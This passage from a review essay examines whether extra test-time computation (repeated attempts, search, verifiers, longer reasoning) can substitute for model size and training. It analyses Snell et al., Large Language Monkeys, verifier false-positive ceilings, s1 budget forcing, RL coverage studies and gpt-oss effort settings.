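The first version of the paper left out the compute used to run the verifier. The revised version includes it by doubling the compute for answering, and halves the three values of R, so the multiples in the budget table stay the same. But its formula doubles the answering compute for both models, although the large one used no verifier. Undoing the doubling for the large model makes little difference at low R. At the highest R, it cuts the small model's budget from about 16 checked answers to about 9, so the large model's advantage there is bigger than the published comparison suggests.

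All the evidence comes from competition mathematics, which Snell and colleagues chose as a favourable case. In the revised paper they say it is unclear how far the results extend beyond mathematics and other subjects where answers are easy to check, and that in some fields thinking longer may have limits that more training doesn't.

### Reproductions with open models

PaLM 2-S* is a closed model, and the paper came without code. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, by Beeching, Tunstall and Rush (2024), was the first reproduction with models anyone can download. They used Meta's Llama models on 500 MATH problems, with up to 256 attempts per problem. With beam search and 32 attempts, a model with 1 billion parameters matched one with 8 billion, scoring nearly 55%. When they chose the search method by problem difficulty, a model with 3 billion parameters beat one with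 70 billion.

Beam search helped on medium and hard problems, but on easy ones with large compute budgets it did worse than best-of-N and sometimes worse than a majority vote. Once the verifier gave a single step a high score, the whole search narrowed to that line of reasoning. Splitting the search into separate branches that didn't compete with one another reduced the problem.

The revised paper by Snell and colleagues cites this as an independent reproduction. It is only partly independent, because Snell and a co-author shared details of how they had built their system. It also has the original's main weakness, which is that only the small models used search. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) has the same weakness in image generation. It finds that a smaller image model with enough search can beat a larger one that doesn't search.

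### One billion parameters against 405 billion

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) make the most extreme version of the claim in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* They tested Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with between half a billion and 72 billion parameters. They combined these with seven verifiers and three kinds of search, and picked the best combination for each model and difficulty level. The tests were the same 500 MATH problems and the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which has 30 much harder problems.

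With up to 512 attempts, Llama's 1-billion-parameter model scored 72.2% on MATH, while the 405-billion-parameter model scored 71.4%. The difference is four problems out of 500, well within what chance could produce. On AIME, the small model solved three problems and the large one seven. The small model had solved five with fewer attempts, so more attempts didn't help there.

The evidence of beating the largest Llama is stronger for the 3-billion-parameter model, which scored 75.6% against 71.4% on MATH and solved nine AIME problems against seven. As in the 2024 experiment, the large model gave one answer to each problem, writing out its reasoning and always choosing the most likely next token.

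Liu and colleagues calculate that the 3-billion-parameter model used over 200 times less compute in total. Nearly all of the difference comes from training, because they count the answers to only a few hundred test problems. Those answers took the small model 3.07 × 10¹⁷ operations and the large model 4.25 × 10¹⁷. In the budget formula, this corresponds to an R close to zero, where the small model could have made an almost unlimited number of attempts within the budget.

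The total also leaves out the computation used to train the verifier. By the same calculation, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model takes 7.56 × 10²³ operations to train, more than four times as many as the 3-billion-parameter Llama. Several of the verifiers were built on Qwen models of that size or larger. When a small model relies on a larger one to judge its work, its results don't come from extra test-time computation alone.

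Another headline result has a similar problem. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with search scored 83.3% on AIME, ahead of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 at 79.8%, though it was behind on MATH. But the small model had been trained to reason on 800,000 examples generated by DeepSeek-R1. On AIME, the harder test, that training helped far more than search did. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with search reached only 36.7%, while the one trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 63.3% without any search. On MATH, the two were within two points of each other.

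### Do better models gain less?

Liu and colleagues also tried search on the larger Qwen models, and they conclude that extra thinking helps weak models a lot but strong models only a little. Search improved the 1-billion-parameter Llama's MATH score by 154.6% and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen's by only 9.5%.

These percentages exaggerate the difference. A model that starts at 83.8% can't improve by more than 19.3%, however well it searches. The share of its errors that search removes is a fairer measure, and can be worked out from the published scores:

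| Model | One answer | Majority vote | Best search | Errors removed by search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 26.0% | 39.0% | 66.2% | 54% |
| Llama 8B | 49.8% | 66.4% | 80.6% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6% | 47.2% | 76.4% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8% | 83.6% | 91.0% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.4% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8% | 87.2% | 91.8% | 49% |

By this measure, the largest model still removes about half its errors. That share declines somewhat within the Qwen family, but the decline is much smaller than the drop from 154.6% to 9.5%.

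The table also shows that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen scores 91.0% with search, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen scores 83.8% with single answers. When both search, the larger model leads by 0.8 points. That gap may be small because the verifier or the test had reached its limit, since the four Qwen models from 7 to 72 billion parameters all score between 90.6% and 91.8% with search. The 7-billion-parameter model's score also depended on a 72-billion-parameter verifier. With a 7-billion-parameter verifier, it scored 88.0%.

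The blog post *Reproduce the inference time scaling exp* reran part of the Hugging Face experiment, giving every Llama and Qwen model it tested many attempts. It used majority votes and best-of-N but not beam search. Small models again improved more, but the larger ones still reached higher scores. For the Qwen models, the post also counted compute, including the verifier's. By that count, a suitably sized larger model could be more accurate than a small one with many attempts while using about the same compute or less. Scoring the candidates took so much compute that a plain majority vote was sometimes slightly more compute-efficient than using the verifier.

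## Many attempts by a weak model, with perfect and imperfect checking

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave models up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage (how often at least one attempt was right) separately from how often a selection method picked a right answer. The two results support opposite conclusions about whether many attempts can replace ability.

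### How coverage grows

The experiment used five sets of problems: grade-school word problems (GSM8K), competition math problems (MATH), formal proofs (MiniF2F), programming contest problems (CodeContests), and real issues to resolve in open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters made 10,000 independent attempts at each problem. On SWE-bench Lite, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct made 250 attempts at each problem.

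Coverage rose steadily on all five. On SWE-bench Lite, it rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% in one attempt. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, beat all three models when each had a single attempt, but all three passed its score once they had enough attempts. Some of the weakest models gained the most. Coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests for Gemma-2B, a small Google model, and from 0.27% to 57% on MATH for Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters.

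Part of Pythia's gain may be luck, because coverage on MATH depends only on the final answer, and a model that guesses 10,000 times will sometimes hit the right number. Brown and colleagues read 105 of the smaller Llama's solutions to grade-school problems that reached the right answer and found valid reasoning in over 90% of them, but they didn't report a similar check for Pythia.

On a single problem, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is again 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is small, an even chance of success takes about 0.7/p attempts, which is 70 attempts when p is 1% and 7,000 when p is 0.01%. When p is zero, the chance of success is zero for any number of attempts.

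A model that picks its tokens at random gives every possible text some probability, so p is never quite zero, but it can be too small to matter. Eight Pythia models made 10,000 attempts apiece at each of 140 CodeContests problems and solved none. Each model failed 1.4 million times, so its average chance of success per attempt was very likely below about two in a million. The largest Pythia has 12 billion parameters, six times as many as Gemma-2B, so size wasn't the problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training text contained too little code.

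A model's average success rate can also overstate the benefit of repeated attempts. The smaller Llama solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, so ten attempts would give 96% coverage if all the problems were equally hard. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculates from the same data that the real figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Mixing in attempts from a second model, Gemma-7B, added 1.6 percentage points. It would have added 5 if the two models' failures were unrelated, but they fail on mostly the same problems.

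### When cheap attempts beat a better model

On SWE-bench Lite, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved more issues than one attempt by either of two stronger models, at less than a third of the price:

| Model | Attempts per issue | Issues solved | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 5 | 29.6% | $10.80 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 24.0% | $39 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 26.7% | $51 |

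Prices reflect companies' business decisions as well as compute, so the comparison between the two Llama models is more informative. The larger Llama could also use its budget for repeated attempts, unlike the large model in Snell and colleagues' experiment. With equal test-time compute, the smaller Llama always had higher coverage on MATH, the grade-school problems and the formal proofs, but the larger one almost always did better on CodeContests.

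Brown and colleagues also plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale. Models from the same family had curves of nearly the same shape, shifted sideways, so a weaker model needed a roughly constant multiple of a stronger model's attempts to reach any given coverage. This is the experiment's best evidence that attempts can substitute for ability.

But coverage is useful only if someone can recognize the right answer. On MATH, Brown and colleagues tried a majority vote, a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. For the smaller Llama, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%, but accuracy with the best of the three methods rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra attempts produced right answers to more problems, but too few per problem for these methods to find.

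In the programming tasks, the same automatic tests selected and graded the programs, so a faulty program that passed them counted as a success. The tests also rejected some correct programs. They gave inconsistent results for the same code on 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems, and on 35 of 122 CodeContests problems they rejected solutions that the dataset lists as correct.

### How wrong answers that pass set a ceiling

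Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that if a verifier lets some wrong answers through, more attempts can't make up for it. Suppose a verifier passes every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones. A single attempt is right and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability f(1 − p). An accepted answer is therefore right with probability

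p / (p + f(1 − p))

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts raise the chance that the verifier will accept something, but not the chance that an accepted answer is right.

For example, suppose a verifier passes 5% of wrong answers. As attempts increase, accuracy levels off at about 51% for a weak model that is right 5% of the time, and at about 97% for a strong model that is right 60% of the time. After 50 attempts, the weak model has a 92% chance of having written a right answer but only a 51% chance of submitting one, which is lower than the strong model's 60% chance of being right in a single unchecked attempt.

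The verifier's acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by 1/f, which here is 20 for both models. The weak model's odds rise from 1:19 to 20:19, and the strong model's rise from 3:2 to 30:1. Because the factor is the same for both, the strong model's accepted answers are still more likely to be right.

Stroebl and colleagues tested the argument on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python exercises. Each exercise comes with a few tests, and other researchers later added many more, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the verifier and the larger sets as the standard of correctness. They collected at least 200 attempts per exercise on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. In one exercise, a program had to return only the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution also turned decimals into whole numbers, and passed the original tests because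 they contained only whole numbers.

The less accurate a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Some weaker models' accepted programs were right less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of attempts would have let those models match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy.

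Exercises with poor tests caused most of this. On 70 of 150 HumanEval exercises and 128 of 321 MBPP exercises, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. A few of these errors are debatable because some exercises don't specify, for instance, what to do with an empty list. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models similarly, but they didn't check.

### When more attempts do harm

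An accepted wrong answer can be worse than no answer, for example if someone then installs faulty software. Stroebl and colleagues gave each right program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong program, and assigned zero when no program was accepted. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with free compute. With a high enough penalty, the best number was zero.

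More attempts can do harm because problems differ in difficulty. The verifier usually accepts a program for an easy problem within a few attempts, so repeated rejections suggest that the problem is hard. In a simplified model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results, 58% of problems are easy and 42% are hard, and each attempt succeeds 87% of the time on easy problems and 13% of the time on hard ones. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. By the formula above, an accepted program is right 96% of the time on an easy problem but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After two rejections, a third attempt is more likely to produce an accepted wrong program (21%) than an accepted right one (15%).

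How soon to stop depends on how much harm a mistake does, which Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate for any real use. The best stopping point also varied between models. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, errors built up much more slowly for Code Llama than for Llama 3.1 70B, so more attempts with Code Llama were worthwhile when mistakes did little harm.

### Strong models' mistakes are harder to catch

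The example with two models assumed that the verifier passes the same share of wrong answers from both. Iyengar reanalysed the HumanEval+ data for 17 models and found that this share rises steeply with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. The pattern was similar on MBPP+ and CodeContests.

This is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' result because they measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, while Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that the tests accept. GPT-4o writes few wrong programs, so even if nearly a third of those pass the tests, most of its accepted programs are still right.

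The simple formula with one value of f can therefore exaggerate a strong model's advantage. If f is 1.5% for the weak model in the example and 31% for the strong one, their ceilings are 78% and 83%, instead of 51% and 97%. The success rates in the example are made up, so these figures only show that the gap can shrink a lot. Stroebl and colleagues examined the accepted programs directly in their experiment and found that weaker models still did worse.

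*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when language models do the checking. Fifteen models judged one another's answers to mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions, and the weaker models' mistakes were easier to detect. When GPT-4o filtered 64 answers per problem, the gap between Google's Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 75.7%. But much of the ability came from GPT-4o, so the smaller model wasn't catching up just by making more attempts.

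When a verifier gives scores instead of a pass or fail, as a fixed set of tests does, its user can adjust the passing score. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 reward models. With a fixed passing score, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's on 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set a separate passing score for each Llama so that 90% of its right answers passed.

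### Better and combined verifiers

One reply to Stroebl and colleagues is that the ceiling comes from the verifier's mistakes, and people can improve verifiers. In the original example, with f at 5% for both models, suppose an answer also has to pass a second check that has the same f but makes unrelated mistakes. Only 0.25% of wrong answers would pass both, and the weak model's ceiling would rise from 51% to 95%.

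*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) puts this into practice with Weaver, a system that combines up to 33 reward models and language-model judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters each. Weaver estimates how reliable each one is, mainly from its pattern of agreement with the others, and gives the more reliable ones more weight. When Weaver chose among repeated attempts by Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, the chosen answers averaged 87.7% on several reasoning and mathematics tests, compared with 86.7% for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. Running so many verifiers takes a lot of compute, but a 400-million-parameter model trained to imitate Weaver kept 98.7% of its accuracy and cut the compute for checking by up to 99.97%.

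Combining verifiers works less well when they make the same mistakes. On 500 MATH problems, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4% and hardly changed final accuracy. Nine judgements helped more on GPQA's graduate science questions, adding 4.8 percentage points to accuracy when the model made 64 attempts. Picking the answer with the highest Weaver score worked very well on MATH but reached only about 43% accuracy on GPQA, less than relying on a single judgement.

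Adding tests can fail for the same reason. *Verification Trap* (2026) looks at programming tasks whose descriptions contain a false premise, with a language model writing the tests. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 had almost no effect on how often a wrong program was selected on HumanEval+, and only a modest effect on MBPP. According to the paper, the false premise had also misled the model writing the tests, so the extra tests repeated the error.

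Choosing more cautiously among scored answers also helps, up to a point. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that always choosing the answer a flawed reward model scores highest can make accuracy rise and then fall as attempts increase, just as a bigger budget made beam search worse on easy problems in Snell and colleagues' work. They designed a selection rule that avoids this decline, but also proved that no rule can guarantee results beyond a limit set by the reward model's errors and by how likely the language model is to write good answers.

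### Perfect checking and what it costs

A formal proof checker removes the ceiling. If no wrong answer can pass, f is zero and every accepted answer is right, even if the model writes a right one only once in a million attempts. Rejecting some valid proofs matters less, because the model can keep trying. Proof-checked mathematics is therefore especially well suited to repeated attempts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that with perfect verifiers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama can match a 70-billion-parameter one and even GPT-4o on both MATH and MiniF2F. The MiniF2F result is more useful in practice, because the proof checker Lean can verify answers there, while perfect checking on ordinary MATH problems requires an answer key.

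With perfect checking, the number of attempts a weak model needs to match one attempt by a model with success rate q is

ln(1 − q) / ln(1 − p)

With a perfect checker, a model that is right 5% of the time needs 18 attempts to match one that is right 60% of the time. A model that is right 0.01% of the time needs about 9,200, and one that is right one time in a million needs about 916,000. Attempts can therefore replace ability as long as someone can pay for them, and the equal-performance curve keeps sloping.

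If the verifier passes 5% of wrong answers, more attempts can raise accuracy only up to a limit. The model that is right 5% of the time can reach 50% accuracy with 36 attempts, but it can't reach 60% with any number of attempts unless the model or the verifier improves.

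## Models trained to think longer: o1, o3, R1 and s1

Most of the models in the repeated-attempts experiments had not been trained to use extra time, so the researchers had to structure it with voting, search and verifiers. From late 2024, developers trained models to think at length on their own.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable problems

The main method is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model writes a solution, and a verifier gives it a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*). Training then makes rewarded solutions more likely. Nobody has to grade individual steps, so developers can use very large numbers of problems.

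In a common version called GRPO, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and each attempt gets a score of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight attempts are right, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, it scores about +2.6, so a rare success has a stronger effect. If all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

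If attempts that include checking or a second approach succeed more often, training makes those behaviors more common. The chain of thought then grows longer, even though the reward doesn't depend on the solution's length.

### The first reasoning models

OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against training compute and one against test-time compute. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* notes that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute. If ten times as much compute adds 15 points, for example, the next 15 points take a hundred times the original amount. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Toby Ord warns that many people got excited about such results because they misread them. The line looks like steady progress because each equal step along the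 horizontal axis multiplies the compute.

OpenAI announced o3 that December. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the average paid online worker scores 75%, an early version of o3 scored 75.7% at the lower of two compute settings. That cost about $200 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. *Scaling inference* reports a score of 88% at the higher setting, but ARC Prize's table doesn't list a cost for it.

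ARC Prize had to choose a number of samples as well as an effort setting for the early o3, so the model used parallel as well as serial thinking. The version OpenAI released in 2025 scored 60.8% at high effort for 50 cents per puzzle. The early version cost 400 times as much and scored 15 points higher, though the two may differ in more than the amount of thinking. More spending didn't always help, since o3-pro cost $4.16 per puzzle and scored 59.3%.

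In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, the first model with downloadable weights to match o1. R1 beat o1 on AIME, by 79.8% to 74.4%, but scored only 15.8% on ARC-AGI. DeepSeek also tried a "zero" setting, which applies reinforcement learning directly to the pretrained base model without first training it on worked examples.

Newer models have since beaten these scores. The early o3 also set a record of 25% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of that test's hardest tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Models have also largely solved many other tests that were hard in 2024.

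### A thousand examples and the word "Wait"

OpenAI didn't publish its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar result. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had a Google reasoning model write out its thinking and answer for each. From these they chose 1,000 that were well formatted, varied and too hard for two ordinary Qwen models. They then trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to imitate the 1,000 solutions, without reinforcement learning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips.

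A method called budget forcing controls how long the model s1-32B thinks. To shorten the thinking, a program inserts the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:", which makes the model give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the program blocks that marker when the model is about to stop and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry". After "Wait" is added, it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

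| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH (500 problems) | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| After training on 1,000 examples | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| With budget forcing as well | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| 32B model trained on 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 94.8% | 77.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training, which raised the model's score on AIME's 30 problems from 8 to 15. Budget forcing raised it to 17. The choice of training examples also mattered. The model solved 11 problems when trained on 1,000 random examples, 15 when trained on the chosen 1,000, and 16 when trained on all 59,000.

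The gain from "Wait" levelled off at about six repetitions, after which the model tended to loop. When the researchers instead used the prompt to ask for more steps, allowing up to 512, the model's text exceeded its context window on 12 of the 30 AIME problems.

Muennighoff and colleagues also resampled each answer from s1-32B until it fell under a length limit, and found that accuracy went down as the limit went up. Their explanation is that the model tends to write short solutions when it is on the right track from the start and long ones when it has made mistakes and has to go back. Comparing long and short answers from the same model therefore doesn't show what extra thinking does. Budget forcing is a better test because the experimenter changes the length.

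Without the new training, the Qwen model couldn't match s1 even with a majority vote over 64 attempts. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason from the many examples of reasoning in its pretraining data, and that the 1,000 new examples only activated this ability. But the new examples came from a stronger reasoning model, so they may also have taught it something new.

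### What the training is worth

Epoch AI compared early reasoning models with ordinary ones and estimated that they had gained the equivalent of ten times more training compute. It fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and the compute used to train them, then used the curve to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score. It divided that amount by the compute used to train the reasoning model's ordinary counterpart. For o1 and its counterpart GPT-4o, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about ninefold, even though reasoning training had probably added less than 20% to the training compute.

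The estimates ranged from 1 to 100 across the models and tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain was four times as large on a mock AIME as on GPQA. Reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks in Epoch AI's wider collection. They gained little on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests that reasoning training works best where answers are easy to check, though it found exceptions.

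These figures combine the effects of better training and longer thinking. Epoch AI tried to separate them using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking, using the same parameters. Epoch AI treated the improvement from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 without extended thinking as the effect of training, and the further improvement with it as the effect of longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. If the total gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, each was worth about a threefold increase.

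Extended thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens. On these figures, an order of magnitude more training compute had the same effect as 2 to 2.6 orders of magnitude more thinking, compared with 1.2 in Jones's Hex experiment. The calculation is rough because the total gain is very uncertain, and Claude 3.7 may have had other improvements besides reasoning training.

### Does the training add ability?

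When a reasoning model solves a problem that its base model got wrong, the base model may have been unable to solve it or just unlikely to solve it on one try. Yue and colleagues tested this by comparing coverage before and after reinforcement learning, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They used several Qwen models and a Llama model on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and gave the base models no worked examples.

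With one attempt, the trained models did better. With tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually went ahead. Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Right in one attempt | At least one right in 256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
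| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled single-attempt accuracy, but coverage fell. Another trained Qwen model solved 19 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its base model solved those 19 and four others. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already find, and may make some rarer solutions harder to find.

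As with Pythia on MATH, some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random 1,024 times has a 64% chance of hitting it. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that the base model could sometimes get right without reasoning, and the pattern remained in the 18 that were left. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME they could judge only six problems for each model, and found valid reasoning for five of the base model's and four of the trained model's. The programming results showed the same pattern and are stronger evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

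The fall in coverage may be partly due to the small training set. Most of it happened between steps 150 and 450, when single-attempt accuracy rose by 16 points on the 2,000 training problems but only 3 points on the others. Much of that training therefore seems to have taught the model to solve those particular problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning had higher coverage than its base model at every number of attempts. This fits how the two methods work, since reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already produces, while a stronger model's solutions can contain steps the weaker model would rarely try.

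Two later experiments support this account, with qualifications. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen model failed before training and solved after it. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. But training for another 2,000 steps after accuracy seemed to plateau raised it from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning. *Select and Improve* (2026) first taught some models to solve problems by working forwards, some by working backwards and some by either method. Reinforcement learning then taught the models that knew both methods to choose the right one for each problem. Models that knew only one stopped improving at about 50% or 60% accuracy on harder problems, and made almost no progress on the type that required the other method.

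### Problems the base model never solved

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would let a model do things its base model can't. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) cites an earlier paper, ProRL, which argues that it can. Abdulsalam and colleagues studied the question in an artificial language simple enough that a program can check every step. They pretrained a small model on rules that replace one string of letters with another, such as "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying the rules one at a time took too many tokens.

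With 1,024 attempts, the pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model could solve such problems within 16 attempts. It had learned to combine several rules into one step, for example replacing "bae" directly with "a", and reused these shortcuts on later problems. The combined steps began to spread only after about 5,000 rounds of training, so an experiment that stopped early would have missed them, and they became more common than single steps after about 12,500.

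Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar effect when Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, simplified logic circuits. After training, it solved problems within 16 attempts that it had rarely solved in 1,024 attempts before. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can build new methods out of steps a model already knows. But the hard problems in the artificial language were hard because of the token limit. With more tokens, the untrained model might have solved some of them one rule at a time. If so, training replaced thinking time by teaching the model to reach the same result in fewer steps.

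A model learns nothing from a problem under GRPO when every attempt fails. To address this, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used 256 attempts per problem to find those at the edge of what a model could solve. They trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole cycle three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, coverage at 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. Because the new method relies on a stronger model's solutions, it doesn't show that a model can achieve this gain without such help.

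The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. A short run of reinforcement learning on ordinary problems mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already sometimes do. Longer training can teach it new methods, at least when it already knows the component steps, and outside examples can supply steps it lacks. Reliability is valuable in itself, because a model that is usually right on its first attempt doesn't need a verifier to pick out its rare correct answers.

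### Thinking for longer than in training

Thinking longer may also help a model only up to the length it was trained to think for. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, distinguishes two cases for a model that never thinks for more than 100,000 tokens during reinforcement learning. In the first, more thinking improves its answers up to 100,000 tokens and then stops helping. In the second, which Tillman calls compute extrapolation, its answers keep improving at a million tokens or more.

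The definition has to allow for unusual training tasks. If a developer lets a model think ten thousand times longer than usual on a single task, the model will hardly learn to think for that long. Tillman therefore sets the training limit, N, so that 99% of training compute goes to tasks that use no more than N each. Two measures describe what happens beyond N:

- The ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. If a model keeps improving up to 20N, its ceiling is 20.
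- The slope compares the improvement beyond N with what the trend below N would predict. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and the trend predicts 60% at 10N. If it actually scores 54%, the slope is 0.4, because it made four of the ten points expected.

Tillman believes that o1 and R1 stopped gaining from longer thinking at about their training limits, and that developers began to get past those limits only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Tillman expects high ceilings where partial progress is easy to recognize, as in mathematics and computer security, and thinks there may be no ceiling in many cases.

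s1-32B levelled off after about six "Waits", which resembles the first case. This is weak support, because s1-32B learned by imitation and adding "Wait" is a crude way to prolong thinking. Muennighoff and colleagues left open whether a model trained by reinforcement learning would keep improving for longer. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, sees some reason to think that new models can reach scores that earlier ones could hardly have reached at any expense. That fits Tillman's view, but the same pattern could appear if models got better without changing how they use time. To decide between these explanations, outsiders would need figures they don't have on how much compute developers use per task in training.

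In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast on Epoch AI's index of general capability in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted or mastered later. Others attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents helping with the research.

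Vinge's faster mind gets more time but is otherwise unchanged. How much a language model benefits from more time depends heavily on its training. The Qwen model behind s1-32B gained much less from voting over 64 answers than from learning to write one long chain of thought, which took only seven chip-hours of training. A measured limit on how much one model gains from more time may therefore reflect how its developers trained it to think, and a later model of the same size may be able to use much more.

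## Small and large models of one family at different effort settings

The most direct way to test whether thinking can replace training is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, running each with both a little and a lot of thinking. Snell and colleagues let only the small model think for long, and pooled public scores mix models from different years. Since 2025, developers have released model families in several sizes, each size with its own effort settings, which largely avoids both problems.

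### OpenAI's two open models

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a user sets the effort with a keyword in the model's instructions, such as "Reasoning: low", and both models learned in training to write longer chains of thought at higher levels. These are some of the scores OpenAI published, in percent:

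| Test | 20b low | 20b medium | 20b high | 120b low | 120b medium | 120b high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 72.1 | 91.7 | 50.4 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 56.8 | 66.0 | 71.5 | 67.1 | 73.1 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software issues) | 37.4 | 53.2 | 60.7 | 47.9 | 52.6 | 62.4 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 80.4 | 84.0 | 85.3 | 85.9 | 88.0 | 90.0 |
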